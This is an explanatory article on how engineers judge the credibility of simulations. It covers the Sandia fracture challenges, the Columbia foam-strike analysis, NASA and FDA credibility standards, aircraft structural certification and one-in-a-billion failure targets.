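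*The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) reports every team's predictions in the next contest. The part was a stainless-steel bar, 3D-printed from metal powder, with channels and a hidden cavity. The 21 teams came from 14 institutions, but seven of the teams were from one university class and had shared some information. The bar carried 7.9 kilonewtons when a measured length of it had stretched by 0.25 millimetres, and 19 teams had predicted this load to within 10 per cent. At 1 millimetre of stretch, the bar was tearing and carried 6.5 kilonewtons, while the predictions ranged from almost zero to 9 kilonewtons. All the teams correctly predicted where the tear would start and the path it would take.

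Only two teams stayed within the scatter of the measurements at all four stretches compared. Most of the others predicted that the bar would start to tear earlier than it did, which is the safer mistake when a life depends on the bar. But at a stretch of 1 millimetre, five of the twenty teams that gave a figure predicted that the bar would carry more than it did. One of the five expected the middle 60 per cent of bars to carry between 7.74 and 7.76 kilonewtons, but the measured range was 5.99 to 6.96. An engineer who relied on this prediction would have been very confident in a wrong answer, though teams more often made their ranges too wide.

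The pattern fits what engineers know about the equations. Before tearing starts, the load depends on stiffness and on how the metal hardens as it stretches, and both are easy to measure in a simple pulling test. Tearing depends on how tiny voids grow and join up, which the teams modeled in many different ways. Accurate predictions before tearing are therefore poor evidence that a simulation will predict tearing accurately, even for the same bar.

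*The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller contest among five teams, all from Sandia. The teams had to predict how fast a falling punch must travel to break through an aluminium structure. All the answers were of the right order of magnitude, but even the best were 20 to 30 per cent off. One team reduced its error to 3 per cent in a second attempt, after it had seen the results. This is weaker evidence than an equally accurate blind prediction would have been. The organisers had provided new calibration tests in the meantime, so the team may have understood the metal better, or it may just have adjusted its model towards a known answer. Finding out which would require a blind prediction of another puncture test.

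### Outside the tested conditions

In the fourth contest, the teams' first calibration tests mostly pulled the aluminium apart, whereas the punch sheared it. The teams were therefore using their models under conditions in which nobody had compared the models with measurements.

Those conditions make up the validation domain, which NASA describes as the region that encloses all the inputs for which the model agrees well enough with measurements. One successful comparison validates the model at one point, so engineers vary the inputs to map out a region. Ideally, the region covers all the conditions the product will meet. NASA's example is a model of the electric current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when other parts of the station shade them. The model simplified the station's shape, but its results matched measurements sent down from orbit. NASA would give this comparison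 the top score for validation on its credibility scale, partly because the tested conditions spanned the whole range of operation.

The region is usually too large to cover with experiments. If six factors affect the result, such as speed, temperature and the age of the material, and each is tested at five values, testing every combination would take 5⁶ = 15,625 experiments. Engineers do far fewer and rely on the model for the conditions in between. This is reasonable if the behaviour changes smoothly, but not if, say, a structure resonates at a speed between two of the tested ones.

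The model may still be right outside the domain, but the experiments no longer provide evidence that it is. The timber beam would break at 10 kilonewtons per metre, twice its intended load. An engineer who measured the sag only at loads up to 6 kilonewtons per metre might find the formula accurate every time. At 12 kilonewtons per metre, the formula predicts a sag of about 55 millimetres, even though the beam would already have broken.

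An engineer can't estimate a model's error outside the tested range from the errors inside it alone. Suppose the model is off by 1, 2 and 4 per cent at three steadily increasing speeds (invented figures). At the next speed, the error will be 8 per cent if it keeps doubling, or 6 per cent if it grows by the same amount as last time. If the air starts to separate from the wing, the error could be 50 per cent. To predict which of these will happen, the engineer needs to understand the physics, including what could change between the last tested speed and the next one.

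The aircraft industry wants to make predictions of this kind. Bekemeyer and colleagues, who work at the German aerospace centre DLR, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, define predictive capability as using a model to forecast the state of a physical system, with the relevant uncertainties, under conditions "for which the computational model has not been validated". The definition suits their goal of certification by analysis, which means replacing some certification tests with simulation shown to be accurate enough. A model that manufacturers could use only where they already had flight measurements would not save them any flight tests.

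Bekemeyer and colleagues have set a practice problem that adds an antenna cover, about 3 metres long and 33 centimetres high, to the top of the Common Research Model's fuselage. Participants have to calculate the air pressure on the cover in conditions from normal cruise at 85 per cent of the speed of sound to a dive at 96 per cent. They then work out whether the pins that hold the cover are strong enough, and how confident they are. They are due to present their answers in January 2027. The organisers do not say how much confidence would be enough, because that needs agreement with the regulators. This is a large omission, since two of the organisers' four employers build airliners and would gain from doing fewer tests. It is still an honest one, because simulation cannot determine how much risk passengers should accept.

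### Can anyone validate a model?

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean showing that the model is true, not just that a program has solved its equations. They were writing about the earth sciences, where people use groundwater models, for example, to judge whether a site is fit for nuclear waste.

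Their first reason is that such systems are open. Water flows in from places nobody has measured, and the properties of the rock between two boreholes are partly guesswork. Their second reason is that different models can give the same output. Two errors in one model can also cancel out, as they might in a beam model with the wrong stiffness and the wrong supports. If a model predicts that the water level will rise, and it does, it is therefore a fallacy to conclude that the model is true. Agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model, and they concluded that models are most useful for exploring ideas and challenging assumptions.

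Engineers usually reply that they never claimed the model was true. NASA and many others define validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". A beam formula that ignores the grain of the wood is false, but it may predict the sag of a floor to within 5 per cent, which is accurate enough for the builder.

Roache doesn't accept even this definition as it stands. He counts eight ways to read it, depending on whether validation includes a pass mark, requires experimental data, and requires a particular use. He thinks it requires experimental data, but not a pass mark or a particular use. A comparison between a turbulence model and a measured flow still holds when someone finds a new use for the model twenty years later. In his view, validation produces a measured difference between simulation and experiment, with its uncertainty,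 at stated conditions.

This reply is easier to defend because it claims so little. Oreskes and her colleagues are right that agreement cannot prove a model true, but an engineer who reports an error of 0.9 to 9.1 at one set of conditions has not claimed that it does. Their doubt about prediction still holds, because naming an intended use does not support a model if that use lies outside the tested conditions, and Roache's measured difference applies only where somebody measured it. Beyond those conditions, the engineer relies on an argument that the same physics still applies.

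That argument is often good in engineering, partly because engineers can close their systems to some extent. They can specify that a beam must stay dry, forbid pilots from exceeding a certain speed, or build a second specimen and break it. But nobody can keep the groundwater under a waste store within its tested range for ten thousand years.

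## Standards for deciding how far to trust a simulation

In January 2003, foam insulation came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 80 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a damage formula far outside the conditions in which anyone had tested it, and they concluded that Columbia could probably land safely. It broke up on 1 February as it returned through the atmosphere, killing all seven people on board. NASA later wrote a standard for judging how much a decision should depend on a simulation, and the medical device industry has borrowed parts of it.

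### The foam strike on Columbia

Engineers at Boeing estimated the size and speed of the foam from film of the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss, found that their estimates were remarkably accurate. To work out the damage, they used a formula called Crater. Engineers in the Apollo programme had written the original version to estimate the pits that tiny meteoroids make, and others had adapted it to the brittle tiles that protected the shuttle's underside from heat. For debris of a given shape and material, it amounts to

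*p* = *Kd*(*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3),

where *p* is the depth of the damage, *d* the diameter of the debris, *V* its speed at right angles to the tile, and *V*₀ the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating. *K* covers everything else, including a constant that engineers had fitted to tests.

Those tests used pieces of ice and foam of at most 3 cubic inches, a little more than a golf ball, against single tiles. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. The foam that hit Columbia was about 20 litres, 400 times as large, and one of Boeing's two estimates put it at 640 times.

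Checking the inputs one at a time made the gap look smaller. Of the four that the Board compares with Crater's limits, only the foam's diameter was too large, at three times the maximum. Its speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were acceptable. But *V*₀ was also a guess. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the briefing Boeing gave during the flight, lists a *V*₀ of 63 metres per second for the largest test pieces and 10 for the foam. With a *V*₀ of 10, the formula gives damage 86 millimetres deep in the lightest type of tile, and with 20 it gives 63 millimetres. These tiles were between 43 and 71 millimetres thick, so in some places *V*₀ alone determined whether the formula predicted that the foam would go right through.

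The briefing's main results cover nine combinations of tile and location. In six of them, the predicted damage was deeper than the tile was thick. In the worst, the predicted depth was 119 millimetres, in a tile at most 71 millimetres thick. Taken literally, these results meant the aluminium frame underneath would be exposed to the heat of re-entry.

The engineers discounted the prediction for two reasons. In the tests with small debris, Crater had predicted more damage than the tiles suffered, so engineers regarded it as conservative, meaning that it erred on the safe side. Crater also did not account for the much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Boeing's slides did warn that the strike was "significantly outside of test database", but this was the last point under a heading that presented the page as evidence of conservatism.

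Crater's overestimates of damage in tests with small pieces were weak evidence that it would be safe to rely on for a large piece of foam. It overestimated partly because the coating stopped small pieces that should have broken through according to the formula. Parker and colleagues observed that foam can do great damage once it has broken the coating. A formula can therefore overestimate the damage from pieces that barely get through and still underestimate the damage from a piece that gets through easily.

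The fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, not the tiles. The edge was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a composite about 6 millimetres thick. The engineers had a similar formula for these panels, which others had fitted in 1984 to tests with a small cylinder of ice. It predicted that debris striking at more than about 15 degrees would go through a panel, and on one of its possible paths the foam struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is softer and lighter than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would survive. They had no tests of foam on these panels. Some of them were uncomfortable with the judgement, but nobody did another analysis.

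After the accident, investigators fired foam at real panels. An early shot cracked one, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). The journalist Graham Warwick reported that on 7 July a 0.76-kilogram piece travelling at 237 metres per second made a hole about 400 millimetres across, which surprised the testers. A member of the Board said the test had established the direct cause of the loss.

Both formulas gave alarming numbers, but the engineers overruled them based on a judgement that was no better tested. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it in this case. Nobody fully explained to the mission's managers how uncertain the estimate for the panels was.

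### NASA's standard

In 2004, a NASA review of the Board's findings called for the standard, and NASA issued the first full version in 2008. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. They are compulsory only if a project's own directives cite them, although NASA highly recommends the standard for critical decisions. According to its handbook, NASA depends on models more than most industries do because many spacecraft are one of a kind and hard to test in the conditions they will meet, while an airliner can spend many hours in test flights.

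A project first uses a grid to assess how critical the model is. One side shows how bad a wrong decision could be, in five steps from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death or permanent disability. The other shows how much the decision depends on the model, also in five steps. The lowest step is for a model that adds little to ample test data from the real system, and the highest is for a model that is the only information available. Six of the 25 boxes are red, and a project whose model falls in one of them should follow the standard completely. When lives are at stake, a model falls in a red box once its influence is moderate, meaning it counts about as much as the available measurements. The estimates for Columbia would have been in a red box.

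The project then scores the model from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern the model as its developers built it:

- the source of its data
- numerical verification
- validation
- technical review
- management of the work

The other six concern the particular use:

- how closely it resembles earlier uses and stays within the tested range
- the source of the inputs
- the treatment of uncertainty
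- how well people know which inputs the result is sensitive to
- technical review
- management of the work

A score of 0 means there isn't enough evidence. The model reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level.

The levels for validation show how the scale works. The timber beam is an added illustration.

| Level | What NASA requires | For the timber beam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the evidence is insufficient | An engineer has used the formula without asking whether it suits a floor |
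| 1 | The intended use is clear, and the concept behind the model suits it | An engineer has confirmed that bending theory suits a floor beam |
| 2 | Agreement with measurements on a representative system, within the working range, for at least some important results | The formula matches the sag of similar beams in a laboratory |
| 3 | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, over a significant part of the working range, for all important results | It matches this beam in a test hall as damp as the house, for sag and for strength |
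| 4 | Agreement with the real system where it operates, over the whole working range, for all results | It matches the finished floor in the house, at every load and in every season |

For levels 2 to 4, a project may compare its model with a more detailed model instead of with measurements, if the detailed model meets the same level. But no model can reach level 4 unless someone has measured the real system in operation. For example, the space station power model that NASA would give its top score represents solar arrays that were already in orbit. A model of an unbuilt spacecraft cannot score 4, although engineers need models most before a spacecraft is built.

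NASA doesn't set a minimum score. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports how far the model falls short of them.

When engineers give a simulation result to decision makers, NASA requires them to report its problems too. If they used the model outside its permitted uses or its validation domain, they must attach a warning that states the limit, how far they exceeded it and their assessment of the effect on the result. They must also report assumptions that do not hold, accuracy targets the model missed, error messages and known defects. They must estimate the uncertainty, describe it in words, or state clearly that no estimate is available. NASA also requires them to report the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model, and recommends including dissenting opinions.

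Much of this seems to have been missing in January 2003. Parker and colleagues did state the limit and how far the strike exceeded it, by comparing the 1,920 cubic inches of foam with the 3 cubic inches in the tests. But they did not say how this affected the prediction. Nobody knew, and a manager who read that nobody knew might have taken the strike more seriously.

Better reporting might still not have saved the crew, because a standard for reporting simulations cannot make managers look for other evidence. People at NASA made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to seek any. A picture could have been better evidence than either formula.

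### Question, context and risk in medical devices

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices. NASA notes that V&V 40 adapts several concepts from NASA's own standard. In November 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that takes the same approach for companies that submit simulations when seeking approval for a device. An FDA scientist's presentation, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), explains the steps.

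A company begins with the question of interest, which concerns the device rather than the model. It then states the context of use, which is what the model will calculate and how the result will be used alongside other evidence. Next it assesses the model risk, meaning the chance that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. As in NASA's grid, this risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a mistake would be. Neither factor has a natural unit, so although people sometimes describe the risk as influence times consequence, in practice they rank each factor as low, medium or high and combine the ranks. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence the company should collect.

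A stent is a small tube of metal mesh that holds an artery open. Each heartbeat squeezes it slightly, and at 70 beats a minute that makes about 370 million squeezes in ten years. Repeated loads can crack metal even when each one is far too small to break it, which engineers call fatigue.

Pathmanathan advises against questions as broad as "Is the device safe?" His example of a narrower question is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst likely radial loads, which squeeze it from all sides. But a narrow question can leave out other loads. A stent in the leg also bends and twists when the patient walks, so the company needs a separate question about that, just as the beam needed a separate check for the plaster ceiling.

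In his example, the company uses simulation and fatigue tests to estimate a factor of safety. Suppose that in the simulation the mesh stretches by 0.25 per cent at its worst point with each beat, and that metal samples in the laboratory survive 370 million stretches of 0.40 per cent (invented figures). The factor of safety is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6.

A broken stent can injure or kill, so the consequence of a mistake is high. The model's influence depends on how much physical testing the company also does. If it puts finished stents of every size through 370 million squeezes on a test rig, the simulation is only supporting evidence. If it tests one size and relies on the simulation for the others, both the model's influence and the risk are much higher.

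In the high-risk case, the company would need to test the program on problems with known answers, as Aycock and colleagues did with Abaqus. It would refine the mesh of elements around the tight curves, where the metal stretches most. It would also squeeze real stents on a bench and compare the measured force with the simulated one. Pathmanathan grades such comparisons by their number of samples: one, several but too few for statistics, or a statistically relevant number. Because a life is at stake, the company should aim for a statistically relevant number.

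Even testing many samples might not be enough, because the bench test measures the force on the whole stent, while fatigue depends on the stretching at one tiny spot. The simulation could match the measured force and still get the stretching badly wrong, much as the Sandia teams predicted the load on a metal bar well until the bar began to tear. The company could look for more relevant evidence, for instance by deliberately overloading stents until they break and checking whether they crack where the simulation shows the most stretching.

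The company should explain, both before and after collecting its evidence, why that evidence is adequate. Before the work starts, it can send the plan to the FDA for comment. Afterwards, whether the evidence is adequate depends partly on how close the result is to the safety limit. Suppose the evidence shows that the simulation may underestimate the stretching by 15 per cent of the calculated value. The true factor of safety could then be 1.4 instead of 1.6, which is still comfortable. For another stent with a calculated factor of 1.1, the same error would reduce it to 0.96 and the stent could break, so the same evidence would not be enough to rely on the model.

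The FDA accepts more kinds of evidence than V&V 40, which Pathmanathan says implicitly assumes well-controlled bench tests planned for the purpose. A company may also use results from living bodies or whole populations, or show that the model's equations and assumptions are plausible. But the FDA's guidance does not specify how much credibility a submission needs, which remains a matter of engineering and clinical judgement.

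### Do the scores measure accuracy?

One objection to scales like NASA's is that they grade how the work was done more than how accurate the results are. Four of the eleven factors are about reviews and management, and two are about where data came from. Even the validation levels depend on how close a match the project has defined as good enough. At a minimum, NASA requires the simulation's uncertainty range to overlap that of the measurements, which is easier when the measurements are more uncertain. On projects that accept errors of up to 20 per cent, a model that matches the real system to within 2 per cent over its whole working range and one that matches it to within 15 per cent could both score 4 for validation.

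NASA can reply that the scores were never meant to measure accuracy. It says nobody can assess credibility directly, only the factors that contribute to it, and that engineers must report uncertainty separately. It also warns against combining the scores, which is sensible because a high average can hide a serious weakness. A model that scored 4 on ten factors but 1 on how well it suited the use would average 3.7.

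The case of Crater supports this reply. Its test record was good in that its errors were on the safe side, so a grade based only on that record would have been reassuring. But a model can score 2 or more for use only if it is used within its limits. Crater was used outside its limits, so it would have scored at most 1, and managers would have seen a weakness that was not visible in its test record.

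Still, the objection is right about the limits of the scores. A decision maker cannot tell from a 4 for management whether the answer is off by 2 per cent or 15, and a project can report its scores while stating that it has no estimate of the uncertainty. That project would score 0 for uncertainty, and a manager should pay more attention to that 0 than to any 4s in other categories.

### Models that learn from data

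Crater had few adjustable numbers, and engineers could read the whole formula. A machine-learning model may have millions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting them to examples. The FDA's 2023 guidance does not cover standalone machine-learning models. If a company combines one with a physics-based model, the guidance covers only the physics-based part.

The FDA deals with AI in other documents. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, and another draft on using AI to support decisions about drugs. The draft on drugs also begins with a question of interest, a context of use and an assessment of model risk, so the same approach can be used for models without physical equations. The evidence has to be different, though, because there are no known equations to check.

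NASA decided to use the same standard for conventional simulations and AI models. In its February 2026 handbook, NASA says the standard should apply in most cases where an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, but is less relevant to chatbots and note-taking tools. Engineers should find out where the training data came from and what assumptions lie behind them, explain how they built and trained the model, and test it on independent data.

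NASA considers the choice of training data perhaps the most important part of the evidence. Engineers should show that the data cover both normal and abnormal conditions, and that the model has not learned coincidental patterns. They should also ask whether the data are "too clean", because a model trained only on tidy laboratory readings may fail on noisy ones from a real sensor. And they should have enough data to fit every adjustable number in the model with the confidence that the application needs. That is very demanding, because many neural networks (the usual kind of machine-learning model) have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Engineers who use such a network will have to rely mainly on independent tests.

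Commercial models make this harder, because customers often cannot examine the model or its training data. NASA notes that even "open" models often come without their training data, which can make them difficult or impossible to evaluate. Aycock and colleagues could work out in advance the right answers to check Abaqus against, but a model that learned from data has to be checked against measurements. A customer who can't see the training data can't tell whether it included those measurements, in which case the test would show only that the model can reproduce data it was trained on.

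Engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate a slow physics simulation to get answers faster. NASA warns that the network inherits all the simulation's assumptions and limits and adds its own. In this case, engineers can at least check the network's answers against the original simulation by running it again.

It is also harder to tell when a network is outside its tested range. Crater's limits fitted in a short table, so anyone who looked could see that a 6-inch diameter exceeded the 2-inch maximum. A network that takes photographs as input has no useful table like this, because every pixel can be within its normal range while the whole picture is unlike anything in the training data.

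## Certifying aircraft by test and analysis

An airliner's maker has to persuade a regulator that each simulation it relies on is good enough for its purpose. It also has to test parts, a whole airframe and flying prototypes. If the regulator is satisfied, it certifies the design by issuing a type certificate.

### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer applies to its home regulator, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. They first agree which rules apply, usually those in force on the date of application. For large American aircraft, these are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If a design has a feature that the rules' writers didn't foresee, the regulator adds special conditions for it.

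They then agree how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets each rule: by calculation, laboratory test, ground test, flight test or inspection. Some rules leave little choice. The current text in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires pilots to stall the aircraft in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns. In a stall with the wings level, the aircraft may not roll more than about 20 degrees before they recover. It helps to settle the method before the results come in, as with the pass mark for a validation experiment.

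The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing and report, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve them on its behalf. It keeps other decisions for itself, particularly those about new or risky features. The employees know the design better than an outsider would, but their employer gains if they approve it.

Inspectors check that each test article matches its drawings, because a test of a different article is poor evidence about the design. Company pilots fly the test manoeuvres, and the regulator's pilots then fly some of them. The aerospace professor Juan Alonso told the journalist Keith Button that the manoeuvres typically take 12 to 18 months.

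The type certificate covers only the design. The factory needs a separate approval to build copies, and each aircraft needs its own certificate. The regulator also monitors the design in service, which is known as continued airworthiness. Manufacturers have to report serious defects, and the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, an order that owners must obey to keep flying.

According to The Conversation's *The Airbus A380 wing cracks*, cracks in A380 wings first came to light on a Qantas aircraft that was under repair after an engine explosion. The next month, EASA ordered inspections of 20 aircraft. EASA's *AD 2012-0089R1* (2012) deals with other cracks, which engineers found in the front spar, a main beam of the wing, during a fatigue test. In such a test, engineers repeatedly load a complete airframe to imitate years of flights. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* describes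 one that used 100 hydraulic actuators and ran from 1995, the year the 777 entered service, to 1997. A fatigue test can continue after passengers start flying, provided the test airframe has been through many more simulated flights than any aircraft in the fleet has flown.

### When analysis is enough

The strength rules start from the limit load, the largest load that engineers expect in service. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent change of shape. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5, and the structure must carry this load for at least three seconds without failing. If the limit for a hard pull-up is 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, the wings must carry 3.75 times its weight.

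The factor leaves room for weak material, rare events and mistakes in the calculations. But if the limit load itself is much too low, a wing can pass a properly run strength test because the test load is too low as well. Part 25 therefore requires manufacturers to check their methods for calculating loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* lists loads that engineers typically predict badly even on familiar aircraft, including those on flaps and slats and on a tail shaken by disturbed air.

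The factor can differ from 1.5 for loads that follow a system failure. Since 2024, section 25.302 has tied it to the probability of the failure, so a likelier failure requires a larger factor. The crew must get a warning if a failure leaves the aircraft with a factor below 1.25.

Section 25.307 governs how the manufacturer proves strength. It allows analysis alone only for the kind of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases, the manufacturer must test to loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to ultimate load. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) dates the basic principle to the early 1940s and divides structures into three classes:

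| Class | What it means | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Materials or design concepts differ significantly from anything tested, or existing analysis cannot predict the behaviour well enough | Analysis supported by new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable to a tested design | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with some additional testing |
| Derivative | Nearly identical to a tested design, including its stress levels | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

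If a heavier version of an aircraft has thicker parts and larger fasteners but the same materials and layout, the original tests may be enough. If the designers change the spacing of the wing ribs, they may need new tests. The FAA regards finite-element models of complex modern structures as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

Designers are allowed to rely on analysis because of the test record of similar structures, so they lose that permission when they depart from what others have built and tested. An unusual wing proposed by an AI system would count as new structure, however good the design was.

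Relying on tests alone is possible in principle but rarely practical, because an aircraft has to withstand many combinations of speed, weight and manoeuvre, and a test to ultimate load often bends the specimen permanently. Engineers therefore test a few severe conditions and use analysis for the rest. Sometimes they combine in one test the worst loads for different parts.

The one specimen a manufacturer tests may also be stronger than average. If a part is the only path for a flight load and the manufacturer relies on tests alone, it must allow for this. For metal parts, it may do so by raising the test load by 15 per cent. The manufacturer doesn't need to make a correction if other parts can take over the load when one fails.

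### Three airframes that broke

In January 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards by about 25 feet (7.6 metres) until they snapped. Aviation Week reported that they broke at the predicted failure point. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the load as 154 per cent of the limit load, against the required 150 per cent. This is close to ideal for an airliner, because more strength would add weight to every flight.

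Airbus aimed for a similar result with the A380 and missed. The test wing broke in Toulouse in February 2006, according to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* gives the load as 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3 per cent below the required 1.5. Alain Garcia, who ran engineering at Airbus, said the company had been saving weight and its finite-element calculations had shown "no margin at ultimate load". If the model predicted failure at 1.5, its error was about 3 per cent, a figure AIN (2006) also reports. The best teams in the fourth Sandia contest had much larger errors, of 20 to 30 per cent, but the A380 wing still fell short of the requirement because its design had no spare strength.

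Garcia gave this explanation after the wing had broken. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes a report that Airbus engineers had earlier planned to measure the wing's remaining strength after the ultimate-load trials, which suggests they expected it to survive. The 3 per cent therefore doesn't count as a blind prediction. Predictions can also be much less accurate. In the first strength test of the C-17, a military transport, the wing broke at 128 per cent of its design limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force, McDonnell Say C-17 Test ‘Unclear’*.

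Airbus began fitting a small set of reinforcements on the production line while it redesigned some components, the journalist Max Kingsley-Jones reported. *A380 modification because of the test results*, a forum post copied from a trade magazine, describes strips on top of the stringers, the long stiffeners that support the wing skin. On wings already built, the strips and their bolts added 30 kilograms. The joint head of Airbus's parent company insisted that nobody would repeat the test, Flight International reported.

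Boeing came even closer with the 777X in September 2019, when the fuselage failed at 1.48 times limit load. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* reports that the test bent the wings up by more than 28 feet and pushed the nose and tail down. Boeing had also pressurised the cabin beyond normal levels, which the rules do not typically require for this test. The skin under the fuselage buckled and tore just behind the wing, and the escaping air ripped part of the way up the side and blew out a passenger door while six FAA observers watched. Boeing kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot compare the failure with Boeing's prediction. The article predicted that regulators would let Boeing show by analysis that reinforcing the damaged area was enough.

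When a test contradicts the analysis, the FAA asks the manufacturer to find the cause. Whether another test is needed then depends on how well engineers understand the failure and whether the test results support the corrected analysis. Relying on the corrected analysis can be reasonable, because instruments across the airframe record how it deforms until it breaks, so engineers can see where the model was right. For the A380, they also had to extrapolate only from 1.45 to 1.5 times the limit load, a far smaller step than the one from the test pieces to the foam that hit Columbia. But no reinforced A380 wing had carried the full load, and stiffening one part can shift load onto the parts around it.

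Boeing retested the 787 after finding a weakness where the wing joins the body. Aerospace Testing International reports that the company reinforced the airframe at 34 places and loaded it to the limit load in November 2009, two weeks before the first flight. The airframe passed the ultimate-load test in March 2010. Boeing says the 787 programme also included more than 100,000 smaller tests, but engineers still needed to load the complete airframe.

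Boeing stopped the 787's ultimate-load test at 1.5 times limit load because broken composite wings can release harmful fibres. The test showed that the structure met the requirement but not how much more load it could carry, so it was a weaker check on the predicted strength than the 777 test, in which Boeing broke the wings.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers can measure a wing's strength by breaking it, but they can't use a similar test to measure how often an aircraft will lose all its hydraulic power or flight computers, because such failures should almost never happen. For these systems, Section 25.1309 requires that a catastrophic failure, one that would be expected to kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single fault. In their guidance, regulators interpret "extremely improbable" as about once per billion flight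 hours or less often.

The number comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set it, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. That made one in 10 million hours a sensible limit for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them.

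Testing cannot show that a design meets the target. If failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of getting through *n* hours without one is e^(−*λn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a good run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To lower this bound to one in a billion, engineers need 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year would take 750 years to fly that long. Flight testing for 3,000 hours without a failure would lower the bound only to one in a thousand, which is a million times too high.

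In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for computers that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Based on the trend for one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

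Service experience can test the overall budget sooner. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew about 30 million hours without a catastrophic system failure, that would support a rate of one in 10 million per flight hour for all such failures combined. This would take about seven and a half years. But passengers would be on board throughout, and any important change to the design would weaken the evidence.

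### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers use fault trees to calculate probabilities as low as one in a billion from probabilities large enough to measure by testing. A fault tree starts with the event they want to avoid, such as the loss of all flight control, and branches down into the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers add the probabilities of unlikely faults if any one of them is enough to cause the event, and multiply the probabilities of independent faults if they must all happen together.

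Suppose an aircraft has three control channels, any one of which can fly it, and each fails on average once in 1,000 hours (invented numbers). On a one-hour flight, the chance of losing all three is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a single channel in a few thousand hours. On a ten-hour flight, though, each channel has about a 1 per cent chance of failing, so the chance of losing all three is one in a million, or one in 10 million per hour. The same channels would miss the target by a factor of 100.

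Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in 1,000 comes from something that stops all three, such as a fire beside their wiring, the aircraft loses control about once in a million hours. That is 1,000 times more often than the target allows, and making each channel slightly better hardly helps. To meet the target, engineers would have to show that fewer than one channel failure in a million has a shared cause, which is about as hard to test as the original claim.

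They therefore rely on the design to support the channels' independence. They give the channels separate power supplies, route the wires through different parts of the aircraft, and search the drawings for anything the channels share. But Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis is feasible only if few components interact, and only in simple ways.

Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for physical faults in well-separated hardware, although they say nobody can prove or test it. They reject it for design mistakes. Three copies of a program contain the same bug and will fail on the same input. Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write the programs. If three such versions run every second, each fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, the whole system will fail about once in 100 million hours. If their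 failures are not independent, the chance of the system failing in any given hour could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can refute independence in unreliable programs but can never confirm it in extremely reliable ones. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for a century and probably see no joint failure, even if that rate was 1,000 times what independence predicted.

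Regulators accept an industry standard for software, DO-178C, instead of asking for a failure probability. It requires developers to do more reviews and testing when a software failure would have worse effects. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from measures such as how fast developers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. A failure probability of one in a billion for an airliner may therefore include worn pumps and broken wires but not programming errors.

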